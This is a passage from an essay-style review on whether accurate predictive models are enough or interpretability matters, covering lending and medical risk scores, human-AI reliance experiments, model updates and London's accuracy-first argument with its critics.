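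The score may not even show how accurate the model is in the place where the data were collected. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so its test data leave out everyone it refused. Liu and colleagues report that testing lending models on approved applicants gave a misleading picture of accuracy among all applicants.

### Whether small gains survive in use

Hand thought that problems like these would cancel out much of the advantage of complicated models. A simple model captures the large, obvious patterns in the data, and further complexity captures smaller and smaller ones. He expected the large patterns to last as conditions changed, and the small ones to disappear.

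He tested this on personal loans that a large British bank had made between 1993 and 1997. He put the customers in date order, trained a simple linear formula and a decision tree on every other one of the first 5,000, and tested both on customers up to the 60,000th. The tree was better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The loans lasted two years, so the bank would have had to wait about that long to learn which of the first 5,000 customers had repaid. By then it would have been dealing with roughly the 40,000th customer, so the tree's advantage would have begun to fade just as the bank was ready to use it.

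Friedman agreed that conditions change but doubted that older, simpler methods were safer. Modern methods have a setting that controls how closely they fit the training data, and a developer who expects change can choose a looser fit than the usual tests indicate. Some older methods have no such setting. Friedman also objected to Hand's estimate that simple models have most of the predictive power of complex ones. On more than half of the ten data sets Hand reported, a linear formula made at least 45% more errors than the best method. On one set of images, the formula's error rate was 8.3% and the best method's was 1.4%. Friedman wrote that if a machine for reading postcodes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail.

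In *Rejoinder*, Hand accepted the postcode example but thought handwriting probably changes little over time. Where conditions change quickly, he wouldn't put much trust even in a tenfold reduction in the error rate, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

The two positions are fairly compatible. A lead of two percentage points may be worth having when a model reads handwriting, but not worth much when it predicts how borrowers will behave two years from now. Hand's result is a reason to discount small differences in accuracy. That includes the lead of today's tabular foundation models in credit scoring, until lenders have tested it over several years. His result isn't evidence that interpretable models cope better with change, because his loan data came from a single bank and his more complicated model was a decision tree, which people can read if it is small enough.

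### When a good prediction is a poor guide to action

Liu and colleagues contrast two decisions. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only has to predict rain, because everyone knows what an umbrella does and carrying one doesn't affect the weather. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug has to know how the patient would fare with it and without it, and a forecast of how ill the patient will become covers only one of those cases.

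In their notation, Y(0) is what happens to a person without help and Y(1) is what happens with it. X stands for what the institution knows about the person, and E for an average over similar people. If Y measures something good, such as months in work, the two quantities are

need: E[Y(0) | X], where a low value means greater need;

benefit: E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X].

Most risk models estimate neither of these exactly. They predict a person's outcome from what happened to similar people in the past, some of whom received help. The asthma rule made accurate predictions of this kind, but doctors needed to know what would happen to asthma patients without intensive treatment.

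Even a perfect estimate of need can lead an organisation to help the wrong people. In an invented example, a hospital has places for 100 patients in a programme to prevent readmission. One group of 100 patients has a 60% risk of readmission, which the programme would reduce to 55%. Another group of 100 has a 30% risk, which it would reduce to 15%. If the hospital used a flawless risk model to choose the patients at highest risk, it would enrol the first group and prevent 5 readmissions, whereas enrolling the second group would prevent 15.

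A similar problem arose in an American programme for people receiving unemployment insurance. The programme scored claimants from 1 to 20 on how long they were likely to stay on benefits, and required those with high scores to attend employment and training services. Liu and colleagues describe a 2003 study of one state's model, which made better predictions than other states' models. The study found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Better predictions would therefore have identified the long-term unemployed more reliably, but would not have directed the services to those who would gain most.

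The people with the greatest need sometimes benefit most from help. In Cook County, Illinois, pretrial supervision seemed slightly more effective at preventing missed court dates among riskier defendants, though its estimated effect also varied by race. In Los Angeles, researchers predict who will become homeless so that outreach workers can offer them cash. If the cash works for nearly everyone, predicting who will need it is enough. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems similarly give programme places to the patients with the greatest needs, assuming that these patients will benefit most.

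An institution may also decide to help the worst-off first, even if others would gain more. An accurate estimate of need then directly serves the institution's purpose. Liu and colleagues accept that there can be good moral reasons for putting the worst-off first, but they want institutions to state those reasons openly instead of presenting the choice as efficient.

Results in education show that accuracy and benefit can be only loosely connected. A study of an early-warning system for school dropout in Wisconsin found weak or no effects on students, and found that help could be targeted just as well with information about schools and districts as with individual risk scores. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that advising based on student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. The trial tested the advising and the use of data together, so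 it doesn't show how much accurate predictions contributed to the gain. Theoretical work that Liu and colleagues cite suggests that when help is very scarce, providing more of it usually does more good than targeting it better.

### What better testing can repair

A defender of accuracy can reply that these are faults in how people score models, and that better scoring can fix them without anyone needing to understand the models.

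The reply is convincing when the recorded answer is wrong and a better one exists. The manufacturer of the health algorithm repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company to change only what the algorithm predicted, from cost to a mixture of cost and health. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The problem is harder to fix when nobody can record the true answer, as with crimes that the police never discover. Researchers can then check whether their conclusions hold for several imperfect records, but they can't remove the doubt about the true answer.

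The easiest fault to correct in an accuracy score is that it counts all errors equally. A developer can weight the errors differently, move the alarm threshold or draw cost curves, whether or not the model is interpretable. People may still disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but inspecting the model wouldn't settle the disagreement.

Wider testing only partly solves the problem of scores that don't hold in new settings. Fazelpour accepts that testing accuracy on varied data may sometimes do more for safety than interpretability would. A hospital that tried the sepsis model on its own past patients would have seen how many cases it missed. But nobody can test a model on next year's borrowers, and Holte, who defended better measurement, conceded that it still couldn't deal with some kinds of change. More data may also repeat the same mistake. If every hospital treats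 asthma patients aggressively, the dangerous rule will look accurate in all of them.

A score based only on past outcomes cannot show that a model directs help to the people who benefit from it. Nobody observes the same person with and without help, so researchers have to run a trial or rely on assumptions about cause and effect. A randomised trial can measure a system's benefit whether the system is opaque or interpretable. But the trial replaces the accuracy score rather than correcting it, because it measures performance directly.

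Trials can also be slow, and some would be dangerous, such as sending asthma patients home to find out whether a model is wrong about them. A faster and safer test would have been to change "asthma" from no to yes in the neural network's input and see whether the predicted risk fell. But someone had to suspect asthma first, and the researchers did because they had seen it in a readable rule. No such rule included chest pain or heart disease, and the researchers didn't discover the patterns involving those conditions until they had an additive model they could read.

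## How people's use of a system changes its results

When a doctor uses a system to help make a diagnosis, the patient needs the final decision to be right. A model that people can follow might lead to better final decisions even if the model itself is slightly less accurate, because they might notice more of its mistakes.

### A formula for combined performance

Suppose a system is right with probability a. People wrongly overrule a share w of its right answers and correct a share c of its wrong ones. The share of final decisions that are right is then

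a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c.

The first term counts the right answers that people accept. The second counts the wrong answers that they replace with right ones. These invented numbers show how a less accurate system can lead to better decisions:

| | a | w | c | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque system | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 86.5% |
| Interpretable system | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 88.9% |

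The interpretable system makes more mistakes, but its users catch about a third of them. If they caught only 16%, the advantage would disappear.

Both results are worse than the 90% that the opaque system would achieve with nobody overruling it. A person improves on a system only by correcting more answers than they spoil:

(1 − a)c > a × w.

If a system is right 90% of the time, a person improves on it only if c, the share of wrong answers they correct, is more than nine times w, the share of right answers they wrongly overrule. At 99%, c has to be more than 99 times w, so a person who wrongly overrules 1% of the right answers would have to correct more than 99% of the wrong ones. An organisation can't always remove the person. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, notes that human oversight is a common requirement for high-risk systems,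 including in the EU's AI Act.

The two rates tend to move together. Someone who becomes more sceptical of a system will reject more of its right answers as well as more of its wrong ones. To raise c without raising w, people have to get better at telling wrong answers from right ones, which explanations are supposed to help them do.

Explanations can also improve the average performance of people working with a system without helping them spot its mistakes. If the system is right 90% of the time, reducing the share of its correct answers that people wrongly override by one percentage point adds 0.9 points to combined performance, while increasing the share of its errors that they correct by one point adds only 0.1. An explanation that only persuades people to accept more of the system's answers may therefore appear successful, although telling them to trust the system might have worked just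 as well.

### What explanations do to the two rates

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave their own answer, saw the system's answer and could then change their minds. Half of them also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the system.

| | No explanation | Highlighted words |
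|---|---|---|
| Switched when they were wrong and the system was right | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the system was wrong | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before seeing the system's answer | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy afterwards | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Without explanations, participants who disagreed with the system kept their own answer about 70% of the time whether they were right or wrong, so they barely told good advice from bad. Those shown highlighted words kept 69.5% of their right answers and 61.1% of their wrong ones. That is some improvement in judgment, but the evidence is weak, because the rise in the first row was of borderline statistical significance and the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly.

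Buijsman cites this experiment as a case in which a system with 86% accuracy failed to improve people's decisions. The system had that accuracy on reviews in general, but Schemmer and colleagues deliberately chose reviews on which it was right only half the time, to study how people respond to wrong advice. Such advice could not be expected to help much. If participants had responded in the same way to advice that was right 86% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated to the system's, those who saw no explanations would have given the right final answer about 65% of the time. That is well above their accuracy alone but 21 points below the system's, so Buijsman's broader point that people waste good advice still holds.

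Other kinds of explanation have made people more willing to accept both right and wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people more likely to switch to right advice than explanations based on features did. But people who saw examples were also less likely to keep their own right answers than people who saw no explanation. In the formula, w and c both fall, and whether that helps depends on how accurate the system is. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations in a game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations didn't reduce the errors that come from relying too much on a system, and sometimes increased them. They did make people faster, which can help when time is short.

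The newest results look similar. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and rejecting wrong advice) by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers warn against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

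A second study from 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, found that people who said they relied more on the system also used its explanations more, while those who used the underlying evidence said they relied on the system less. These are correlations, so people may have looked at the evidence because they already distrusted the system.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of such experiments, found that explanations showing which features mattered rarely led to better decisions than the person or the system could make alone. Some studies found benefits, and many found harm. In the invented example above, c would have to be at least six points higher with the interpretable system than with the opaque one, but none of the experiments described so far found a clear rise in c.

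### What happens when people can read the model

Most of those explanations were post-hoc, so they may have told people little about how the system worked. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested interpretable models more directly by showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula. Some saw the whole formula, with either two features or eight, and others saw only its predictions. The two-feature version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. All versions predicted the same price for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model, not from its accuracy.

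People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. Yet on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Both groups would have done better, on average, by accepting the predictions unchanged.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it gave bathrooms so much weight. People who could see the model's formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the figures distracted these participants from the strange layout, and two later experiments support this. When participants estimated every price themselves before seeing the model's, the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth experiment, but only among people who weren't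 warned that the layout was unusual.

In this work, transparency made people worse at catching mistakes in some conditions, and simple changes to the procedure removed the harm, so the work doesn't prove that transparency generally has this effect. But even with those changes, people who could read the formula were no better at correcting it than people who couldn't.

In the first two experiments, too much detail made people less accurate. Those who saw all eight features and their weights were the worst at guessing the model's output and made the largest errors in their own estimates. An eight-term linear formula would still count as interpretable in most of the benchmarks described earlier.

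The formula did help the researchers find its mistakes. They chose the three-bathroom apartment because they could see the large weight on bathrooms and work out where it would produce a wrong price. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. They had time to study the model and were looking for faults in it, whereas participants were pricing one apartment after another for a flat fee of a few dollars at most.

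### Understanding the model or checking the answer

In response to the weak results, Buijsman points out that in many of the studies, people who saw explanations were no better at predicting what the system would do, which suggests that the explanations hadn't given them any understanding. If so, the studies provide little evidence about whether understanding helps. Fazelpour similarly distinguishes the value of interpretability from the success of particular techniques for achieving it.

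This reply is fair for highlighted words and similar methods, but not for the apartment experiments. People who saw the two-feature formula understood the model better by Buijsman's own test, yet their decisions were no better.

Explanations can help people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments with 731 people who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its suggested path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

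In small and medium mazes, the drawn path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it made them accept fewer. Written directions ("left, up, right") didn't help even in the largest mazes, because following them took so much effort. The clearest explanation turned the path blue once it had crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw that version accepted a wrong suggestion.

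Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. An explanation helps people catch wrong suggestions when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each maze they solved correctly earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

The drawn path helped because people already knew that a route can't go through a wall and could see at a glance that this one did. It didn't teach them how the AI worked, since the AI was only simulated and had no workings to understand. The apartment formula showed people how the model reached its price, but to correct the price they also had to know what a third bathroom is worth in a one-bedroom apartment. Being able to check an answer therefore seems to matter more for catching errors than understanding the model does.

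Reading a model helps when it shows one of the model's assumptions to someone who knows better. A doctor who reads the asthma rule from the pneumonia study, for example, can tell that something is wrong. But few real mistakes are that obvious. If a model puts a patient's risk at 12% when it should be 20%, a doctor may understand every term in the formula and still not notice the error.

Some designers have tried to make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suggest in *To Trust or to Think* that people seldom analyse each recommendation and its explanation, and instead form general habits about when to follow the system. They tested ways of interrupting those habits, such as making people wait before seeing the explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these interruptions led people to accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. People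 also did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so such designs would be hard to sell.

A gentler approach is to explain only part of an answer and let people work out the rest. In 2025, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reported two studies of this approach, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions. In these tasks, as in the mazes, most people can recognise a right answer once they look.

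### What short experiments leave out

Most of these participants were members of the public who did short online tasks for small payments. They had little to lose by being wrong and often knew little about the task. People do only slightly better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, so even with a perfect account of the system's reasons, participants might not have known whether those reasons were good. A radiologist or loan officer could make better use of the same kind of explanation in their own work.

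Other features of the experiments probably made people more careful than they would be at work. The system was wrong about half of the hotel reviews and a fifth of the mazes. Someone who sees one mistake in a hundred has less reason to keep looking. Schemmer and colleagues also point out that asking people for their own answer first, as they did, may reduce overreliance. Since the differences between laboratory and workplace could make people either more or less careful, the values of w and c from these studies are not a sound basis for a forecast for a hospital.

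Average gains can also hide rare but severe failures, as researchers who study safety-critical work warn in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*. A system might improve a control room's routine decisions but worsen its response to emergencies, and the formula would combine both effects into one reassuring figure.

### When a better system makes people less careful

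The formula treats a, w and c as separate numbers, but a change in a system's accuracy can change how people use it. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés with an AI's help. They had to judge the applicants' mathematical ability (Collins, 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). According to Buijsman, recruiters with an AI that was 85% accurate did worse, spent less time on the task and clicked less than those with one that was 75% accurate. Recruiters with the weaker AI were also less likely to select its recommended candidate automatically, according to Harvard's summary of the experiment.

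Suppose the recruiters with the better AI accepted all its recommendations and so were right 85% of the time. By the formula, those with the weaker AI would have had to correct more than 40% of its mistakes to be right more often, even if they never overruled a right answer. If the recruiters with the better AI sometimes overruled it when it was right, the others would have needed to correct fewer mistakes.

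Some recruiters probably did overrule the AI when it was right. Buijsman quotes Dell'Acqua's finding that experienced recruiters did better than inexperienced ones with the weaker AI but worse with the better one, especially when the AI was always right. With an AI that is always right, the experienced recruiters could have done worse only by overruling right answers. Their independence helped them when the AI was poor but hurt them when it was good, so inattention is only part of the explanation.

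People also adjust too little to what they know about a system's accuracy. Buijsman describes a 2019 experiment in which people agreed with a model 81% of the time when researchers told them it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when researchers told them it was 60% accurate. After seeing a model get everything right, people still disagreed with it in 10–15% of cases.

Explanations may help when a system's accuracy changes without warning. In *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, Spatola (2024) gave people a chatbot that provided instructions, answers or both. Buijsman reports that people who got only answers relied on the chatbot more and kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped. Those who relied on it most at the start did worst overall. The instructions seem to have told people how to solve the puzzles rather than how the chatbot had solved them. If so, they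 helped as the path through the maze did, by making an answer easier to check.

The same tool can improve one kind of work and harm another. Buijsman also describes a 2023 study of 758 management consultants, some of whom used the language model GPT-4. On product ideas, those with the model did 40% better than those without it. On business problems that required information the model had missed, they did 23% worse. Brief training in using the model made this loss bigger: it was 29% for trained users and 16% for untrained ones. Users of today's models would still have to recognise which problems the model fails on, although those problems would be different.

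### Training a system for the people who use it

If people check some of a system's answers and accept the rest, its accuracy matters only on the answers that they accept. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, built this into the way a model learns. They assumed that a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one costs β, and that a person who ignores the system and does the task alone spends effort worth λ and is right with probability h. A rational person would then accept the system's answer whenever

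the system's confidence ≥ h − λ / (1 + β).

For a person who is always right, with λ at 0.5 and β at 1, the threshold is 75%. In this invented example, such a person handles 100 cases with one of two models:

| | Accuracy | Confident answers | Uncertain answers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 58 right, 2 wrong | 32 right, 8 wrong | 58 − 2 + 40 × 0.5 = 76 |
| Model B | 85% | 78 right, 2 wrong | 7 right, 13 wrong | 78 − 2 + 20 × 0.5 = 86 |

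The final decisions contain two mistakes with either model, but with model B the person has to work through only 20 cases instead of 40. Model B is wrong about most of its uncertain cases, but this does no harm because the person ignores those answers.

Bansal and colleagues then trained models to maximise this combined score, and tested them with simulated users who behaved exactly as the formula assumes. On an artificial data set, the new models were less accurate but the combined score rose. They also used four real data sets, about credit, rearrest and deaths in hospital. On these, the expected score, which assumes the model's stated confidence is accurate, usually rose, but the score based on actual right and wrong decisions fell on all four. For a linear model of deaths in hospital, the expected score rose from 0.694 to 0.760 while the actual score fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

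Bansal and colleagues have shown that the most accurate model isn't always the best one to work with, but they haven't shown how to train a better one for real tasks. Their approach also doesn't require anyone to understand the model. Users only need to know when to doubt it, and they could learn that from reliable confidence scores even if the model is opaque.

### Why a more accurate update can lead to worse decisions

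People who use a system for months learn where it fails, but an update can make that knowledge out of date. Fazelpour describes research from 2019 showing that an update can raise a model's overall accuracy while making it worse on the cases where users had good reason to rely on it.

Suppose a doctor has 1,000 scans to assess, 800 clear and 200 blurred. She has learned that the system is excellent on clear scans and poor on blurred ones, so she accepts its answers on the clear scans and reads the blurred ones herself.

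| | Clear scans right | Blurred scans right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version alone | 792 | 100 | 89.2% |
| New version alone | 752 | 180 | 93.2% |
| Doctor with old version | 792 | 170 | 96.2% |
| Doctor with new version and old habits | 752 | 170 | 92.2% |

The update raises the system's accuracy by four points but lowers the accuracy of the doctor's decisions by the same amount. The new version makes 40 more mistakes on clear scans, where she no longer checks its answers, and she doesn't benefit from its improvement on blurred scans because she ignores its answers there. Retraining her wouldn't fully solve the problem. If she accepted every answer from the new version, she would be right 93.2% of the time, which is still worse than before the update, because the old version made most of its mistakes on blurred scans, where she could catch them.

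Fazelpour adds that such unexpected changes can also damage experts' trust, so that they stop using a system that would have helped them. One remedy is to train the new version to stay reasonably consistent with what users have learned about the old one. This limits the choice of models and may reduce accuracy somewhat, but decisions can still improve over time. Fazelpour counts this as a way of making a model more interpretable, because its behaviour continues to match what users expect.

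Updates to an interpretable model are easier to explain. If a developer changes one rule in a short list, users can read the new rule and see which cases it affects. With an opaque model, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same cases and show users where the answers differ, but users have to guess from those examples what else has changed.

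## The argument that accuracy should come first

The accuracy-first view is that people should prefer a more accurate system even if nobody can explain its outputs. Its best-known defence comes from medicine. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against any general rule that medical AI must be explainable or interpretable. His argument has four steps:

1. A less accurate system makes more errors.
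2. Those errors harm patients, who go undiagnosed or have tests they don't need.
3. Nothing assures patients of a benefit that makes up for this harm.
4. Therefore "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice".

London applies the argument to people as well as machines. Choosing a less accurate doctor over a more accurate program carries the same risk as choosing a less accurate program.

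### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

London was answering the objection that experts should be able to give reasons for their advice. An engineer can explain each choice in a bridge's design because engineers understand well how loads and materials behave. London thinks people are wrong to expect the same of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century and still aren't certain why it works. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard note in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence* that the cardiologist Eric Topol has made the same point about electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression.

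False explanations can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed this was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements were getting more lung cancer and dying at a higher rate. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful tests deserve more trust than explanations.

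He thinks a readable model can mislead doctors in a similar way. One model linked a negative cocaine test to a higher chance of returning to hospital. A doctor can read that link without learning what explains it or what to do about it, and may wrongly treat the link as causal.

London also replies to the pneumonia case, in which a model learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care. Using it to decide who could go home would have been a mistake, so London would limit each model to the decisions for which researchers have tested it. This is good advice, though testing that decision on patients with asthma would have been dangerous.

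### Reliability instead of understanding

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) argues that a doctor could be justified in believing an output that nobody can explain. It draws on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People trust their eyesight because it is usually right, even if they don't know how it works. By the same reasoning, a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose calculated by a reliable system.

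Durán and Jongsma don't equate reliability with a high accuracy score. They look for four kinds of evidence:

- Developers have compared the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- The results don't come from some arbitrary feature of the model.
- The methods used to build the system have a good record in practice.
- Experts in the subject have judged the system and its results to be sound.

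In the later *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) shows why accuracy isn't enough. In 2016 two computer scientists trained a neural network to classify ID photos as "criminal" or "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 photos and reported accuracy of about 95%. When they retrained the network with random labels to check for overfitting, its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve. Durán still counts the network as unreliable. The reason, given by Buijsman, is that expert knowledge suggests facial structure doesn't indicate criminality.

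Experts could reject that network after hearing one sentence about what it did. They would have had more trouble with the pneumonia network, because asthma is sensible to consider when assessing a patient's lungs and nobody could see how the network used it.

Durán and Jongsma also object to programs that explain opaque models, because such a program is usually opaque itself, so people need a further reason to trust it. This is a fair criticism of post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a short list of rules, which people can read without a second program. Durán and Jongsma accept that transparency could add to the evidence that a system is reliable.

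In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) thinks Durán and Jongsma's formal definition of reliability is too weak. It requires only that a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that has been lucky so far. If the old system was right 55% of the time, a new one that is right 60% of the time might qualify. Their four kinds of evidence are more demanding, but Grote points out that Durán and Jongsma haven't said how accurate or robust a medical system has to be.

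A doctor who has a reliable output still has to decide how to act on it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a system that warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, to be safe. Another thinks it safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects. Both can be justified in believing the warning, even though they act on it differently.

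### Other ways to reach the same ends

People usually want interpretability for the sake of another goal, such as making decisions that are justified or free of discrimination. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that they can often achieve these goals without it. On this view, people who insist on interpretability wrongly treat one possible means to these goals as a goal in itself.

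Buijsman summarises how Krishnan deals with three such aims. The first is to justify a decision, which a system's reliability can do, much as Durán and Jongsma say. The second is to find discrimination, which people can do by comparing a system's results for different groups, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the algorithm that predicted healthcare costs. The third is to combine a person's judgment with a system's when the two disagree. For this, Krishnan thinks it is enough to know which features the system considered.

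Buijsman doubts this last answer, because people in experiments rarely made better decisions when researchers showed them how much each feature mattered. Those results count against any recommendation of that kind of explanation, not just Krishnan's solution.

Krishnan's approach works best when people know what to look for. For example, anyone can compare results by race if they suspect a problem and have a record of each person's race. The approach works less well for faults that nobody suspects, such as the pneumonia network's probable mistake about chest pain.

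### Whether machines face a higher standard than people

Doctors can't fully explain their own decisions either. London points out that experienced doctors rely on associations that others can't inspect, and that equally qualified doctors might reach different conclusions from the same facts. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people expect more openness from machines than they get from each other. People often misunderstand their own motives and invent plausible reasons afterwards. For example, a loan officer might warm to a well-dressed applicant within seconds and later sincerely cite the applicant's finances.

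Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation from machines, but they would ask for one comparable to the explanations people give, instead of an account of the machine's internal calculations. People explain their actions in a few sentences about what they believed and wanted, without describing what happened in their brains. This is a good argument against demanding that people be able to follow every step of a model, but it isn't a reason to prefer accuracy to every kind of understanding.

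Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that some situations justify a higher standard for machines than for people. As Grote presents their criticism, faults in machines come from people's poor design choices, and correcting them requires someone to examine how the machine works. Bias in a model could also harm every applicant to a bank, not only those one biased loan officer sees. Buijsman adds that a person's explanation, however imperfect, gives colleagues something to judge when they decide whether to agree.

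### A cure rate is an outcome, but accuracy is not

In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, presented the accuracy-first view on Twitter as a hypothetical choice. A cancer patient must choose between a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate and an AI surgeon that can't explain how it works but has a 90% cure rate. Hinton asked whether people wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal.

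It is hard to say yes to Hinton's question, since the AI surgeon would cure 100 more patients in every 1,000. But Hinton made the choice easy by giving cure rates. A cure is what the patient wants, and a cure rate already reflects mistakes, complications and anything else that affects the outcome, though the comparison would still be unfair if the AI surgeon had operated on healthier patients. A diagnostic model's accuracy is a less direct measure of benefit to patients, because a correct diagnosis helps only if someone acts on it and the treatment works.

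Suppose 1,000 patients have a tumour that their doctors would otherwise miss, and treatment cures 80% of those who receive it. In this invented example, doctors are less willing to act on warnings they can't understand:

| | Tumours detected | Warnings doctors act on | Patients treated | Patients cured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque system | 900 | 70% | 630 | 504 |
| Interpretable system | 800 | 90% | 720 | 576 |

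The opaque system detects 100 more tumours, but 72 fewer patients recover. If doctors acted on more than 80% of its warnings, it would be the better choice. The example shows only that the ranking can change.

London's comparison with drugs has the same gap. Doctors could accept aspirin without knowing how it worked because they saw that it relieved pain, which is an outcome. Regulators normally approve a new drug because patients in trials did better with it, and a promising laboratory result isn't enough. By London's own figures, about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail. A model's score on held-out records is more like a laboratory result than a trial result, so a hospital that treated models like drugs would take a high score as a reason to start a trial.

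London does ask developers to run trials that compare their systems with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients. He also wants them to state which uses they have tested and to keep checking performance afterwards. Grote praises him for looking beyond accuracy in training. But when London infers harm from errors, he relies on accuracy to predict the results of such a trial.

### Why trial results may not carry over

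Grote doubts that even a successful trial would justify trusting a model the way people trust a drug. If a drug trial includes all the relevant patient groups, researchers often expect similar effects elsewhere. But a model can fail at another hospital in the same city because the cameras, labels or patients are different. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during training, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many images it couldn't grade. Several models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays relied on text on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

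Understanding the model would have helped more in the Covid-19 case than in Thailand. Staff in Thailand could discover the problem by trying the system, without knowing how it worked. The Covid-19 models might have kept scoring well on images from the same sources, so someone had to find out what they relied on. Grote accepts that a model can work well in new places without anyone understanding it, for instance because it learned from very large and varied data. But medical data sets are usually small, partly because privacy rules make them hard to share.

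Grote also worries that London's approach leaves doctors with little to do except defer. Junior doctors may then never develop the judgment they need to notice a mistake. A defender of accuracy could reply that doctors should defer if patients do best that way. This is right for cases like those in the trial, but a hospital also needs people who can cope with cases unlike any the system has handled before.

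Grote also objects, less convincingly, that a model's overall performance may not show that it is reliable for a particular patient. That is true, but it is no reason to hold models to a stricter standard than drugs. A drug trial also measures an average effect and can't guarantee that the drug will help a given person.

### Doctors who reject what they cannot follow

One reply to London, from Hatherley and colleagues, is that an accurate system does no good if doctors ignore it. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing the algorithm perform well. It is most common among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find it opaque. They also describe a study in which some pathologists wanted a system only to point out suspicious areas for them to judge. One said that such a system didn't have to be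 very accurate. These users may care more about why the system marked an area than about how accurate it is.

Hatherley and colleagues argue that even if doctors' preference for interpretable systems is a prejudice, it gives developers a reason to build systems that doctors will use. This is sensible advice to developers but a weaker reply to London, because a hospital could also try to change the doctors' minds. If patients are dying because doctors distrust the more accurate system, training them might save more lives than giving them a less accurate one they like.

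Their more important reply is that better diagnosis may not improve patients' health. In 2022 they saw no evidence that even the most accurate medical AI had done so. Buijsman describes a more encouraging result from a 2023 Swedish study of breast cancer screening, in which an AI system replaced one of the usual two radiologists. Working independently, the radiologist and the system together detected a larger share of cancers than two radiologists did. This supports London's view that tests can show an opaque system's worth. However, the study compared the system with a radiologist, not an interpretable model, and detecting more cancers does not necessarily save more lives.

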